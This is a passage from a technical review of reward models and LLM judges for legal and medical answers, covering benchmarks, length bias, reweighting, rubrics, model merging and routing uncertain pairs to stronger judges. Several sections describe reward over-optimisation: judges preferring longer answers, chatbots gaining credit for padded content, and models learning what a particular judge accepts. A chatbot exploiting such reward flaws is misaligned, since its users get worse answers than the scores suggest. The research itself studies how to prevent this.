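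A model's ranking on LegalRewardBench also predicts how well it chooses answers. Huang and colleagues had ten models each pick the best of four answers from Qwen3 4B on 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks. The models' ranking by results almost exactly matched their ranking on LegalRewardBench (a rank correlation of 0.98). The best judge raised the average score from 51.0 without selection to 54.3, the Qwen-based Skywork model raised it to 52.4, and the older Skywork model slightly lowered it. Even a good legal judge therefore adds little when it chooses among only four answers from a weak chatbot.

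### Judging legal answers against a supplied text

A developer can give the judge model the relevant law instead of relying on what it remembers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models in this setting. Its benchmark, LegalRewardBench, is unrelated to the Chinese benchmark of the same name. It starts from 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, the researchers assembled ten passages that either included the one with the answer or left it out. When that passage is missing, the better response is to say that the material doesn't answer the question.

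Four language models wrote the responses, and another, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them. Lawyers wrote the questions and reference answers but did not check the resulting 1,220 pairs. When Franzone and colleagues repeated the labelling with other language models, 92% of the preferences stayed the same and 1% reversed.

They then trained small language models on different preference pairs and tested how often each model assigned a higher probability to the better response. The table shows accuracy on the legal test.

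| Training pairs | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General pairs with supplied passages | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Legal pairs, rewritten to similar lengths | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General pairs and rewritten legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

General pairs helped more than the original legal pairs, and using both was no better than using the general pairs alone. The legal pairs became useful only after the researchers rewrote them. An honest refusal, such as "the passages don't say", is usually much shorter than a made-up answer, and a complete answer is longer than an incomplete one, so the models could learn to prefer a certain length instead of judging content. Rewriting the responses to similar lengths removed that cue. The test pairs seem to include rewritten refusals too, so some of the 20-point gain may come from familiarity with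 the format. The ranking of the results still suggests that the quality of legal pairs matters more than their number.

Franzone and colleagues also tested yes-or-no questions about US state housing law, with the statute supplied. Of these tests, this one is closest to the tenant's problem. Before training, Ministral 8B answered "yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of the others. After training on the general and Victorian pairs, it was right on 61% of the "yes" questions and 74% of the "no" questions, and its overall accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, gained less than 3 percentage points and stayed below 56%.

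Missing legal knowledge can't be the main reason for these failures, because the judge had the statute. Training on criminal law from another country partly removed Ministral's misleading bias towards "yes". On US bar exam questions, which require more reasoning about conflicting rules, the gains were 0 to 4 points, all within the margin of error.

### Doctors' preferences on medical images

In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 1,026 questions about medical images such as scans and tissue slides. They kept only questions that fewer than three of five small models could answer. Twelve models answered each question, and the researchers picked two of the answers at random. Three general practitioners with four to five years' experience chose the better answer on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality.

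OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors most often, at 68.9%, followed by Qwen2-VL 72B at 65.3%. Five models built for medicine scored between 51.3% and 57.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o's overall score of 52.1% is hard to reconcile with its scores on the 13 parts of the body, which average about 56%. All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree. If two randomly drawn answers are about equally good, a doctor's choice between them is largely a matter of taste, and no judge could predict it reliably. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of three doctors always agreed on 84 uncertain cases, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two answers. Their finding that all three agreed in most of the six categories is more informative, but the sample is small.

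Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL 7B as a judge on 10,000 medical image questions, which raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 57.5% with one method and to 54.9% with another. The preferred answers in the training data came from the 72-billion-parameter version of the same model, and no doctor had chosen them. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the next version, scored 65.0% without this training, a larger improvement than either method produced. Better general abilities can therefore help a medical judge more than training on medical examples labelled by another model.

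### Errors in steps of medical reasoning

A chatbot can reach the right diagnosis through a wrong step, such as overlooking an allergy or inventing a test result. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models detect such errors. They started with correct step-by-step answers, some written by experts and some by language models, to 6,500 medical questions. Language models then inserted errors of up to 14 types into a copy of each answer, and 86 physicians from major Chinese hospitals reviewed the results.

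Two physicians agreed on whether a step was wrong for 84.7% of a sample of 5,763 steps (kappa 0.69). The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 candidates that failed this vote. Like the Chinese legal benchmark, the test is therefore less likely to include cases where experts and language models disagree.

The main measure, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores (harmonic means of precision and recall), one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. It therefore penalises a judge that rejects every step.

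| Judge | PRMScore | Wrong steps found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 57.5 | 60.4% |
| Med-PRM-Reward, an existing medical reward model | 56.1 | 83.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 39.0 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the benchmark's own data | 86.6 | 75.7% |

QwQ found the most errors of any judge in the table but accepted only 16% of the correct steps. The medical reward model also raised many false alarms.

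Training on 6,870 further questions raised Qwen3 8B from 57.5 to 86.6, well ahead of GPT-5.4. Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B reached almost the same score after the same training, so here the data mattered much more than size. The opposite was true for legal knowledge. One reason may be that a reader can spot a made-up test result or a contradiction in the text itself, but can't tell from it that a statute has been repealed.

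The trained models also had an advantage over GPT-5.4, because the same method produced the errors in both training and the test. They may have learned to recognise how a language model writes a deliberate mistake. Zheng and colleagues argue against this, noting that the trained Qwen3 8B found more errors in the experts' answers (81%) than in answers from language models (69%). But a step written by a language model might stand out more among steps written by an expert, so this result doesn't rule out the possibility. Better evidence against it comes from two maths benchmarks, where medical training raised Qwen3 8B's score from 10.8 to 55.3 on one and from 29.6 to 64.3 on the other. Reward models trained on maths transferred less well to medicine, where the best one found only 32% of the wrong steps.

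MedPRMBench also includes one of the closest tests of the skewed-data hypothesis. To measure the value of examples with a missed safety check, Zheng and colleagues trained one model after removing all of them from the training data, and another after removing the same number of other examples matched for source, severity, length and number of errors. The two models had the same size, the same amount of data and labels of similar quality.

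The model trained with the safety examples found 20 percentage points more of the missed safety checks than the model trained without them. Keeping the examples of skipped prerequisites, such as a diagnosis made before the necessary test, raised detection of those errors by 7 points. Both changes raised false alarms on fully correct answers by between 1 and 2 points. Yet keeping the safety examples raised the overall PRMScore by only 0.57, and keeping the prerequisite examples did not raise it significantly. A gap in the training data can therefore cause a large weakness that barely affects the average score.

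The experiment removed every example of an error type, so it doesn't show the effect of cutting that type from 5% of the data to 1%. Even when trained on all the examples, Qwen3 8B found only 53% of skipped prerequisites and 69% of missed safety checks, but 97.5% of wrong quantities. More examples might help with the first two. Part of the difficulty is probably noticing that something is missing, which requires knowing what a careful doctor would have checked.

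Label quality also mattered, but less. Training on data that physicians had not reviewed lowered PRMScore by 1.7 points and the share of errors the model found by 6.6 points. The share of fully correct answers in which the model wrongly flagged an error rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

The reward model scored high on the benchmark but was not good at choosing answers. In five of six tests, using the trained model to pick the best of 64 candidate answers to a medical exam question did worse than a plain vote, which takes the most common answer. Weighting the vote by the model's scores beat a plain vote in all six tests, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

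### What doctors like and what is accurate

Medical preferences can also differ between specialties. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) asked internists which of several automatically written notes of a consultation they preferred. When the researchers tried collecting preferences from other specialties, including obstetrics and emergency medicine, those physicians often disagreed with the internists, for instance about whether the note was for colleagues. A reward model trained on doctors' preferences could therefore depend on which doctors a company hired. One version of the study's model scored 98.8% on the verification measure but 56.2% on the preference measure, so recognising a sound note seems to be a different task from predicting which note a physician will like.

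Detailed medical rubrics don't remove the risk of over-optimisation either. *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a judge checks answers to open-ended medical questions against a list of criteria. When the judge could only give or withhold credit, training rewards reached about 0.79 and the chatbot averaged 49.3 on medical tests. Letting the judge also deduct credit for incorrect content lowered the rewards to about 0.75 but raised the test average to 51.5. This is probably because, without deductions, a longer answer collects more credit even if some of what it adds is wrong.

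Other medical work gives less evidence of how well reward models judge answers. *MedGUIDE* (2025) trained a reward model on six experts' ratings of exam questions and used it to select good questions. *UltraMedical* (2024) compared general and medical reward models on a medical preference dataset from the same project, a set-up that tends to favour models trained on similar labels.

### How often judges agree with experts

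Agreement between experts is a useful yardstick for a judge, because a judge can't agree with all the experts when they disagree with each other. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) measured how often experts agreed with each other and with GPT-4 as a judge in nutrition and mental health. They wrote 25 prompts for each field, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered them. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answers in their own fields, and GPT-4 did the same for both fields.

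| Field | Experts with one another | GPT-4 with experts | GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% | 64% |

With 25 prompts, an agreement rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the gap between GPT-4 and the experts could be due to chance. The four-point gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert is a difference of one prompt.

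The experts' reasons are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, and dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and the ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often missed such faults. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred a short answer that a worried patient could follow. The same preference for length may have helped reward models on the Chinese legal benchmark.

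Szymanski and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's preferences were closer to those of ordinary people, because most of the human feedback used to train chatbots comes from them. They had ten people without professional training in each field judge the same answers. This group agreed significantly more with GPT-4 in its ordinary role than when it acted as an expert, while the dietitians and psychologists agreed slightly more with the expert version. The result is consistent with the idea that a model used as a judge picks up the views of the people whose feedback trained it, but it doesn't show where GPT-4's preferences came from. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

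Automatic judges appear to do better in law. On the Chinese legal benchmark, the law students agreed with the automatic scores about 80% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with one another. But Gemini had a rubric for each question, written by people with legal knowledge, and simple rules scored some of the tasks. GPT-4 had neither in the nutrition and mental health study. Experts' time may be most useful for writing rubrics, since one rubric can be used to score any number of answers to the same question.

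### Civic and everyday tasks

The main reward model benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the legal and medical ones above, do not separately score questions about public benefits, voting, cooking, cleaning or home repairs. The evidence on these tasks comes from studies designed for other purposes.

- **Public services and rights.** The Chinese legal benchmark has 101 pairs on court procedure, regulations and legal policy, which are closer to what the public asks than drafting an indictment is. Huang and colleagues report them only as part of the knowledge level. Franzone and colleagues' housing questions cover tenants' and landlords' law, but with a yes-or-no answer and the statute supplied.
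- **Home repairs and safety.** Before its extra training, Puri and Prakash's Llama-based reward model chose the sound answer in every home and DIY safety pair. This shows only that the model can reject dangerous advice, not that it can tell a good way to fix a leaking tap from a mediocre one.
- **Cooking.** Ferreira and colleagues did not test a reward model on the ratings they collected from Alexa users.
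- **Finance.** Financial advisers did not judge Puri and Prakash's synthetic financial pairs.

A reward model could be good at these tasks without any benchmark showing it. Household questions often need only common knowledge, which a large language model learns in ordinary training. Questions about benefits are more like the tenant's, because the rules differ by place and change from year to year. A reward model may therefore prefer an outdated answer that was correct when the model's training data ended.

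Some of these tests would be easy to build. Eligibility for a benefit usually follows from written rules, so a program could score many answers, as simple rules do for prison sentences in the legal benchmark. Each question would need to specify a place and a date, and some answers would need to be ones that were correct under older rules. For recipes and repairs, people could follow the instructions and report whether they worked. By the earlier calculation, about 250 pairs per domain would be enough.

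Accuracy tests in every domain would not be enough to show that skewed feedback makes reward models weaker in some domains. Researchers would also need to know how many of a model's training pairs came from each domain. Published work on public benefits, cooking and home repairs reports neither the number of training pairs nor the model's accuracy.

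## Ways to correct for the task mix

A reward model can fail in a domain with little feedback because it has too few examples, relies on a misleading cue, learned from unreliable labels, or lacks the knowledge to tell good answers from bad ones. No correction fixes all four problems. The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Correction | Cause it mainly addresses | Main cost |
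|---|---|---|
| Reweight existing pairs | Misleading cues, but only if the model can treat domains differently | Almost nothing |
| Collect more pairs in the thin domain | Too few examples | Users' patience, or experts' time for each pair |
| Give the judge a reference answer or rubric | Missing knowledge and unreliable labels | Experts' time for each prompt |
| Train specialised reward models | Misleading cues | Extra training runs, and a way to choose between models |
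| Send uncertain pairs to a stronger judge | Too few examples and missing knowledge | Running a large model for as long as training lasts |

### Reweighting existing pairs

Reweighting makes some pairs count more than others in the training loss. Every pair in a domain gets the same weight:

w = target share / rated share.

If the target is the use mix, each rating's weight is the chatbot's overall rating rate divided by the rating rate in that domain. For the invented chatbot described earlier, users rated 2% of all conversations, 4% of those about code and 1% of those about law. Each legal rating would therefore get a weight of 2 and each coding rating a weight of 0.5.

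Uneven weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, of which 2% are medical, and wants medicine to count for 20%. The weights are 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 for medical pairs and 0.80 / 0.98 = 0.82 for the rest. Across all pairs, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 26,530, so the effective size is 10,000² / 26,530, or about 3,770. Anything the model learns from all pairs together is about as uncertain as if it had 3,770 equally weighted pairs. There are still only 200 medical pairs, so anything that depends on them alone is as uncertain as before.

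Reweighting can help when a model is able to learn a separate rule for medicine, because giving medicine more weight increases how much that rule reduces the average loss. In the earlier example of the confident tone, reweighting did not correct a model that applied one rule to both coding and medicine. The last column of the table shows how much a separate rule would reduce the average loss in that example.

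| Target share for medicine | Weight on each medical pair | Effective sample size | Loss reduction from a separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no reweighting) | 1 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 9,560 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 5 | 7,540 | 2.7% |
| 20% | 10 | 3,770 | 4.6% |
| 50% | 25 | 780 | 6.7% |

A moderate target looks like the better trade-off here. Raising medicine to 10% reduces the effective sample size by a quarter and more than quadruples the gain from a separate rule. Raising it to 50% reduces the effective sample size by more than nine-tenths.

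Reweighting also magnifies label errors. If 60 of the 200 medical labels are wrong, a weight of 10 makes those 60 count as much as 600 ordinary pairs. Reweighting can also reduce one kind of error but increase another, as it did when Wang, Donoway and Murfet used it to reduce a bias towards elaborate style.

The same weights are also useful for test results, with less risk. A reward model with 85% accuracy on code and 60% on medicine scores 84.5% on a test with 2% medical pairs. It would score 80% on a test that matches a product with 20% medical questions.

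### Collecting more pairs in thin domains

To make medicine 20% of the data without weights, the developer could keep the 9,800 other pairs and add 2,250 medical pairs to the existing 200. The data would then have 2,450 medical pairs out of 12,250, all counted equally.

The cheapest source of additional ratings is the chatbot's own users. The invented chatbot received 20 ratings from 2,000 legal conversations. If the developer asked for a rating at the end of each conversation, and users responded as often as they did to Ferreira and colleagues' cooking and DIY assistant (16.7%), it would receive about 330. But those ratings would come from the same tenants who cannot spot a repealed statute. Asking more often makes most sense for household tasks, where people soon find out whether the advice worked.

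A developer can also set a quota for each domain and send that many conversations to paid annotators. Sorting the conversations by domain is cheap, so the annotators' time is the main cost. If a lawyer needed ten minutes to judge a pair, 2,250 pairs would take 375 hours. Some tasks would take much longer. In the Chinese legal benchmark by Huang and colleagues, queries in writing tasks are on average 11 times as long as those in decision tasks.

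The best evidence that targeted collection works is the medical experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Their reward model detected far more missed safety checks when its training data included examples of them.

Evidence on legal reward models is mixed, even among small ones built from Qwen3 8B. Cai and colleagues trained one on only 2,244 legal pairs. The answers it picked were much better than the average answer in the pool, though slightly worse than those picked by a general Skywork model. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 6,000 legal pairs, and it was worse at judging legal answers than Qwen3 8B was without that training.

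How the teams paired answers may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues paired the best of six answers with the worst, which gives mostly easy contrasts. Cai and colleagues also paired the best answer with the next best, so their model had to learn finer distinctions. But the two teams used different tests, and neither isolated the effect of the pairing method.

### Choosing the most informative pairs

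If labels are expensive, a developer can use them on the comparisons that would teach the reward model most. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their reward model has several final layers, and the differences between the layers' scores indicate how uncertain the model is about an answer. The algorithm uses this uncertainty to choose which two answers to compare. It updates both the reward model and the chatbot after every batch of 64 prompts.

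This method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier methods of this kind cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. They extrapolate that a million labels could match a billion.

A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, supplied all the labels in this experiment by simulating human choices. The simulated choices don't reproduce errors like that of a tenant who likes a letter citing a repealed statute, unless the larger model makes the same mistake. The tenfold saving also comes from several changes combined, including the frequent updates and a small constant added to the training signal to keep the chatbot from suddenly getting worse.

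The method doesn't direct labels towards domains with few labels either. It goes through the prompts in random order and collects one comparison on each, so it chooses which answers to compare but not the subject. If 2% of the prompts were medical, 20,000 labels would include about 400 medical ones. To raise that share, a developer would have to choose prompts by uncertainty as well, or combine the method with domain quotas. The topics that Asghari and colleagues list include writing, coding, maths and science, but not law or medicine.

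### Reference answers

A reference answer supplies the knowledge the judge lacks. Huang and colleagues gave seven models the correct answer to each legal question along with the two answers to compare.

| Judge | All pairs, no reference | All pairs, with reference | Writing, no reference | Writing, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85 | 91.81 | 82.66 | 85.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.54 | 88.73 | 77.42 | 83.47 |
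| Kimi K2.5 | 80.65 | 83.43 | 71.77 | 66.53 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.84 | 86.14 | 75.40 | 78.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.69 | 82.26 | 70.56 | 69.01 |
| GPT-4o | 74.61 | 79.30 | 68.55 | 65.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.78 | 71.11 | 69.76 | 69.35 |

All seven improved overall, by 3 to 8 points. References helped GPT-5.2 most on decisions, such as the length of a prison sentence, where its accuracy rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. A judge model given the correct number of months only has to pick the closer answer.

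Four of the seven models did worse on legal writing, by 0.4 to 5.2 points. With only 124 writing pairs, these drops could be chance. Another plausible explanation is that a good defence pleading can take many forms, so a judge that compares each draft with one example may mark down a good draft for being different.

The benchmark probably overstates the benefit of references. Annotators wrote the scoring rubrics from the same reference answers, so a judge with the reference has much of the information that produced the labels. Even so, references improved accuracy more than the alternatives Huang and colleagues tried. Letting judges reason at length changed the accuracy of five models by between −0.9 and +1.7 points. Qwen3 8B trained on legal pairs scored, at best, about 3 points lower than it did with a reference and no training.

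References are practical for a fixed set of training prompts, because one reference can serve any number of answers to the same question. No reference exists for a question a tenant asks for the first time. References also go out of date when the law changes, so each one should be labeled with a date and a place.

### Rubrics

A rubric can help even when there is no single right answer. Huang and colleagues had five judge models each write a short rubric for the query and then use it to compare the answers. Three improved by 0.2 to 1.3 points, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.9, and Kimi K2.5 lost 8.8. Huang and colleagues suggest that models write generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, which miss the legal issue in the case.

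In *LexReward*, Cai and colleagues score Chinese legal answers using rubrics based on criteria from legal experts. The scores cover style, legal elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning. A program scores style by comparing features such as sentence length and the frequency of legal terms with those of real court judgments. A language model scores the legal elements without seeing a reference answer. The reasoning score comes from fixed rules if the task prescribes the steps, and from a language model otherwise.

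Cai and colleagues then used the rubric scores to form preference pairs and trained one reward model for each of the three qualities.

| Method | Style (accuracy) | Legal elements (average of picked answers) | Reasoning (average of picked answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, or average of the pool | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rubric | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Reward model trained on rubric scores | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
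| General Skywork model (Qwen3 8B) | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

The trained reward models did better than the rubrics that supplied their labels. Cai and colleagues say this is because a rubric often gives two answers the same score, while a trained model can still separate them.

Reinforcement learning with the legal reward models raised the chatbot's score on legal elements from 60.6 to 66.7, while a reward that checked only the final result raised it only to 60.9. The reasoning score rose only from 56.0 to 56.4. The comparison doesn't include a general reward model, so we can't tell whether the legal ones were worth the extra work. A high style score wouldn't protect the tenant, because a letter can read like a real legal document and still cite a repealed statute.

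In medicine, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *MedUPS*, replaced user ratings with a rubric and a model judge. They split published reports of uncommon cases into steps and trained models to predict what the doctors did next, such as ordering a scan or calling a specialist. DeepSeek-Chat gave each predicted step 0, 1 or 2 points on four criteria, and the reward was

R = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) / 14.

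"Grounded" means the known facts of the case support the answer. A prediction with full marks for correctness and grounding but 1 point on each of the other criteria gets 12/14, or 0.86. A wrong and incomplete prediction that fits the facts and has the right amount of detail still gets 6/14, or 0.43.

After reinforcement learning with this reward, Qwen3.6 27B predicted the next step correctly 66.7% of the time, up 11.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5 9B gained 10.6 points, and a medical model, HuatuoGPT-3 8B, gained 6.6. The test had 2,226 decision points, so chance can't explain these gains.

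It is less clear how much of the improvement is medical. DeepSeek-Chat supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the models may have partly learned what that judge accepts. No clinician checked the dataset, and the researchers didn't test other weights for the four criteria. Ordinary training on written answers to the same questions also improved all three models, so part of the gain comes from the questions and not the rubric. The target is also imperfect, since the step a doctor took in an unusual case may not have been the best one.

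### Separate and merged reward models

A developer can give a domain its own reward model, so that cues learned from code can't distort scores in medicine. But Lee and colleagues' experiment with single exam subjects showed that narrow training also has a drawback. A specialised model therefore probably works best if it starts from a general reward model.

Running several large models is expensive, so Cai and colleagues tried to merge their three legal reward models into one by task arithmetic. All three started from the same language model. For each one, the researchers subtracted the starting parameters from the trained ones, which leaves only the changes due to training. They then added all three sets of changes to the starting model:

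merged model = starting model + style changes + element changes + reasoning changes.

The method should work best if the three sets of changes don't interfere with one another. Their directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03 in absolute value (1 would mean identical directions), but the merged model still kept very different amounts of each skill.

| Quality | Baseline | Specialised model | Merged model | Share of the gain kept |
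|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50.0 | 81.75 | 69.75 | 62% |
| Legal elements | 49.63 | 66.32 | 65.77 | 97% |
| Reasoning | 45.41 | 50.46 | 46.84 | 28% |

Low similarity between the changes was therefore not enough to preserve all three skills. Cai and colleagues gave each set of changes a weight of 1, and other weights might give a better balance. Their models judge different qualities, not different subjects, so merging a legal model with a medical one could work better or worse.

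*DogeRM* (2024) instead proposes supplying missing knowledge by merging a general reward model with a language model trained in a particular domain. This greatly reduces the need for preference pairs from that domain. The merger could also carry over weaknesses, such as the poor judgement of legal writing that LegalOne showed on the Chinese legal benchmark.

### Routing prompts by domain

If a developer keeps separate reward models, it needs a classifier to assign each prompt to one of them. Classification errors matter more when the domain is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 prompts are legal, and that the classifier sends 90% of them and 1% of all other prompts to the legal reward model. That model then receives 180 legal prompts and 98 others, so more than a third of the prompts it scores are not legal.

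Suppose also that the legal model is 5 points more accurate than the general one on legal pairs and 15 points less accurate on everything else. Routing would raise accuracy on legal pairs by 4.5 points and lower it on the rest by 0.15 points. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.06 points because legal pairs are a small share of the total. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would reject routing despite the clear gain on legal pairs.

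Requests that span several domains are harder to route to a reward model. If a tenant asks for a Python script and a legal letter, neither a coding nor a legal reward model could judge the whole answer well. A developer could split such answers into parts before scoring them.

### Asking a stronger judge

A system can route comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty, without domain labels. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on 6,766 preference pairs. When that model was uncertain about a comparison, the system sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before answering.

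They distinguish pairs on which people disagree from pairs unlike anything in the training data. A stronger judge can help little when people disagree, so they send it only unfamiliar pairs. Their uncertainty score is at least 1 and rises as a pair gets further from the training examples. Pairs that score above a threshold set by the developer go to the judge. The table shows the results on RM-Bench.

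| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 59.5 | 54.2 | 91.2 | 68.0 | 518 s |
| 44%, chosen at random | 70.1 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 91.6 | 77.1 | 2,615 s |
| 44%, the most uncertain | 73.2 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 81.9 | 3,007 s |
| All | 76.8 | 95.7 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 5,642 s |

Routing by uncertainty raised maths and code, where the reward model was weakest, by 24 points each. Routing hardly changed safety, where the small model was already as good as the judge. Uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer than random ones, but the extra time was worth it. Sending the most uncertain 27% took 2,200 seconds and gave an average of 76.6%, about the same as sending a random 44%.

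The benefit for the finished chatbot was smaller. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, rose from 24.5% to 28.1% after training with the small reward model alone. The win rate was 29.8% when 18% of comparisons were sent to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random.

Xu and colleagues did not test the method on law or medicine. It should help in law if the judge knows more law than the reward model does. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it would, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 9 points higher on their benchmark than the best small reward models.

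The reward model can also misjudge a pair that looks familiar. A few hundred medical pairs in the training data may be enough to lower the uncertainty score for medical questions, even if the model judges them by a rule it learned from coding. The misjudged pairs would then never be sent to a stronger judge.

Even when a second judge does see them, it may make the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Rao and Callison-Burch compared a judge called JEV with three low-priced language models. These models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Asking JEV first and the others only when needed saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

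A model can also spend more effort on hard cases instead of passing them to another model. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a reward model produce five quick answers to the same input. If at least four agreed, it accepted their answer. Otherwise, it wrote several longer chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model chose the best one.

In a set of maths problems, 58% needed no long reasoning. Accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 75.2% when the model always reasoned at length. Xue and colleagues claim savings of 62% in time and 49% in computation. By their own figures, though, time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and computation from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations, a saving of about a third in each.

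This method relies on errors varying from one attempt to the next. If the model has not learned that a statute has been repealed, it may favour the letter that cites it in all five quick answers. Xue and colleagues note that the threshold may need adjusting for specialised domains.

### Abstaining

If no reliable judge is available, the reward model can abstain. Xu and colleagues use a version of this when DeepSeek-R1 can't tell which of two answers is better. The system gives each answer a 50% chance, so the comparison doesn't push the chatbot towards either.

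Abstaining prevents harmful training, but the chatbot learns nothing from the skipped pairs. If a reward model abstained on 80% of legal pairs and 5% of coding pairs, a training set with equal numbers of each would yield almost five times as many useful comparisons about code as about law, bringing back the skew in the task mix. Developers who use this method need to count abstentions by domain and send some of the legal ones to a lawyer. They also need to scale the confidence scores separately for law and code so that the threshold is reliable in each domain.

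A chatbot should sometimes decline to answer, and the reward model should not penalise it for doing so. In the legal preference pairs built by Franzone and colleagues, declining is the preferred response only when the supplied passages don't contain the answer. The pairs also need questions that the passages do answer, because a reward model trained without them could learn to prefer refusals in general.

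Franzone and colleagues also had to change how they calculated scores. Their models score a response by adding up the logarithms of its words' probabilities, which favours short responses, including short refusals. On the legal test, they used the average per token (a word or part of a word) instead. That test had only 156 pairs, so even their best model's accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. They measured only how well the models choose between two finished responses, not whether a chatbot trained with such a reward model would decline at the right times.
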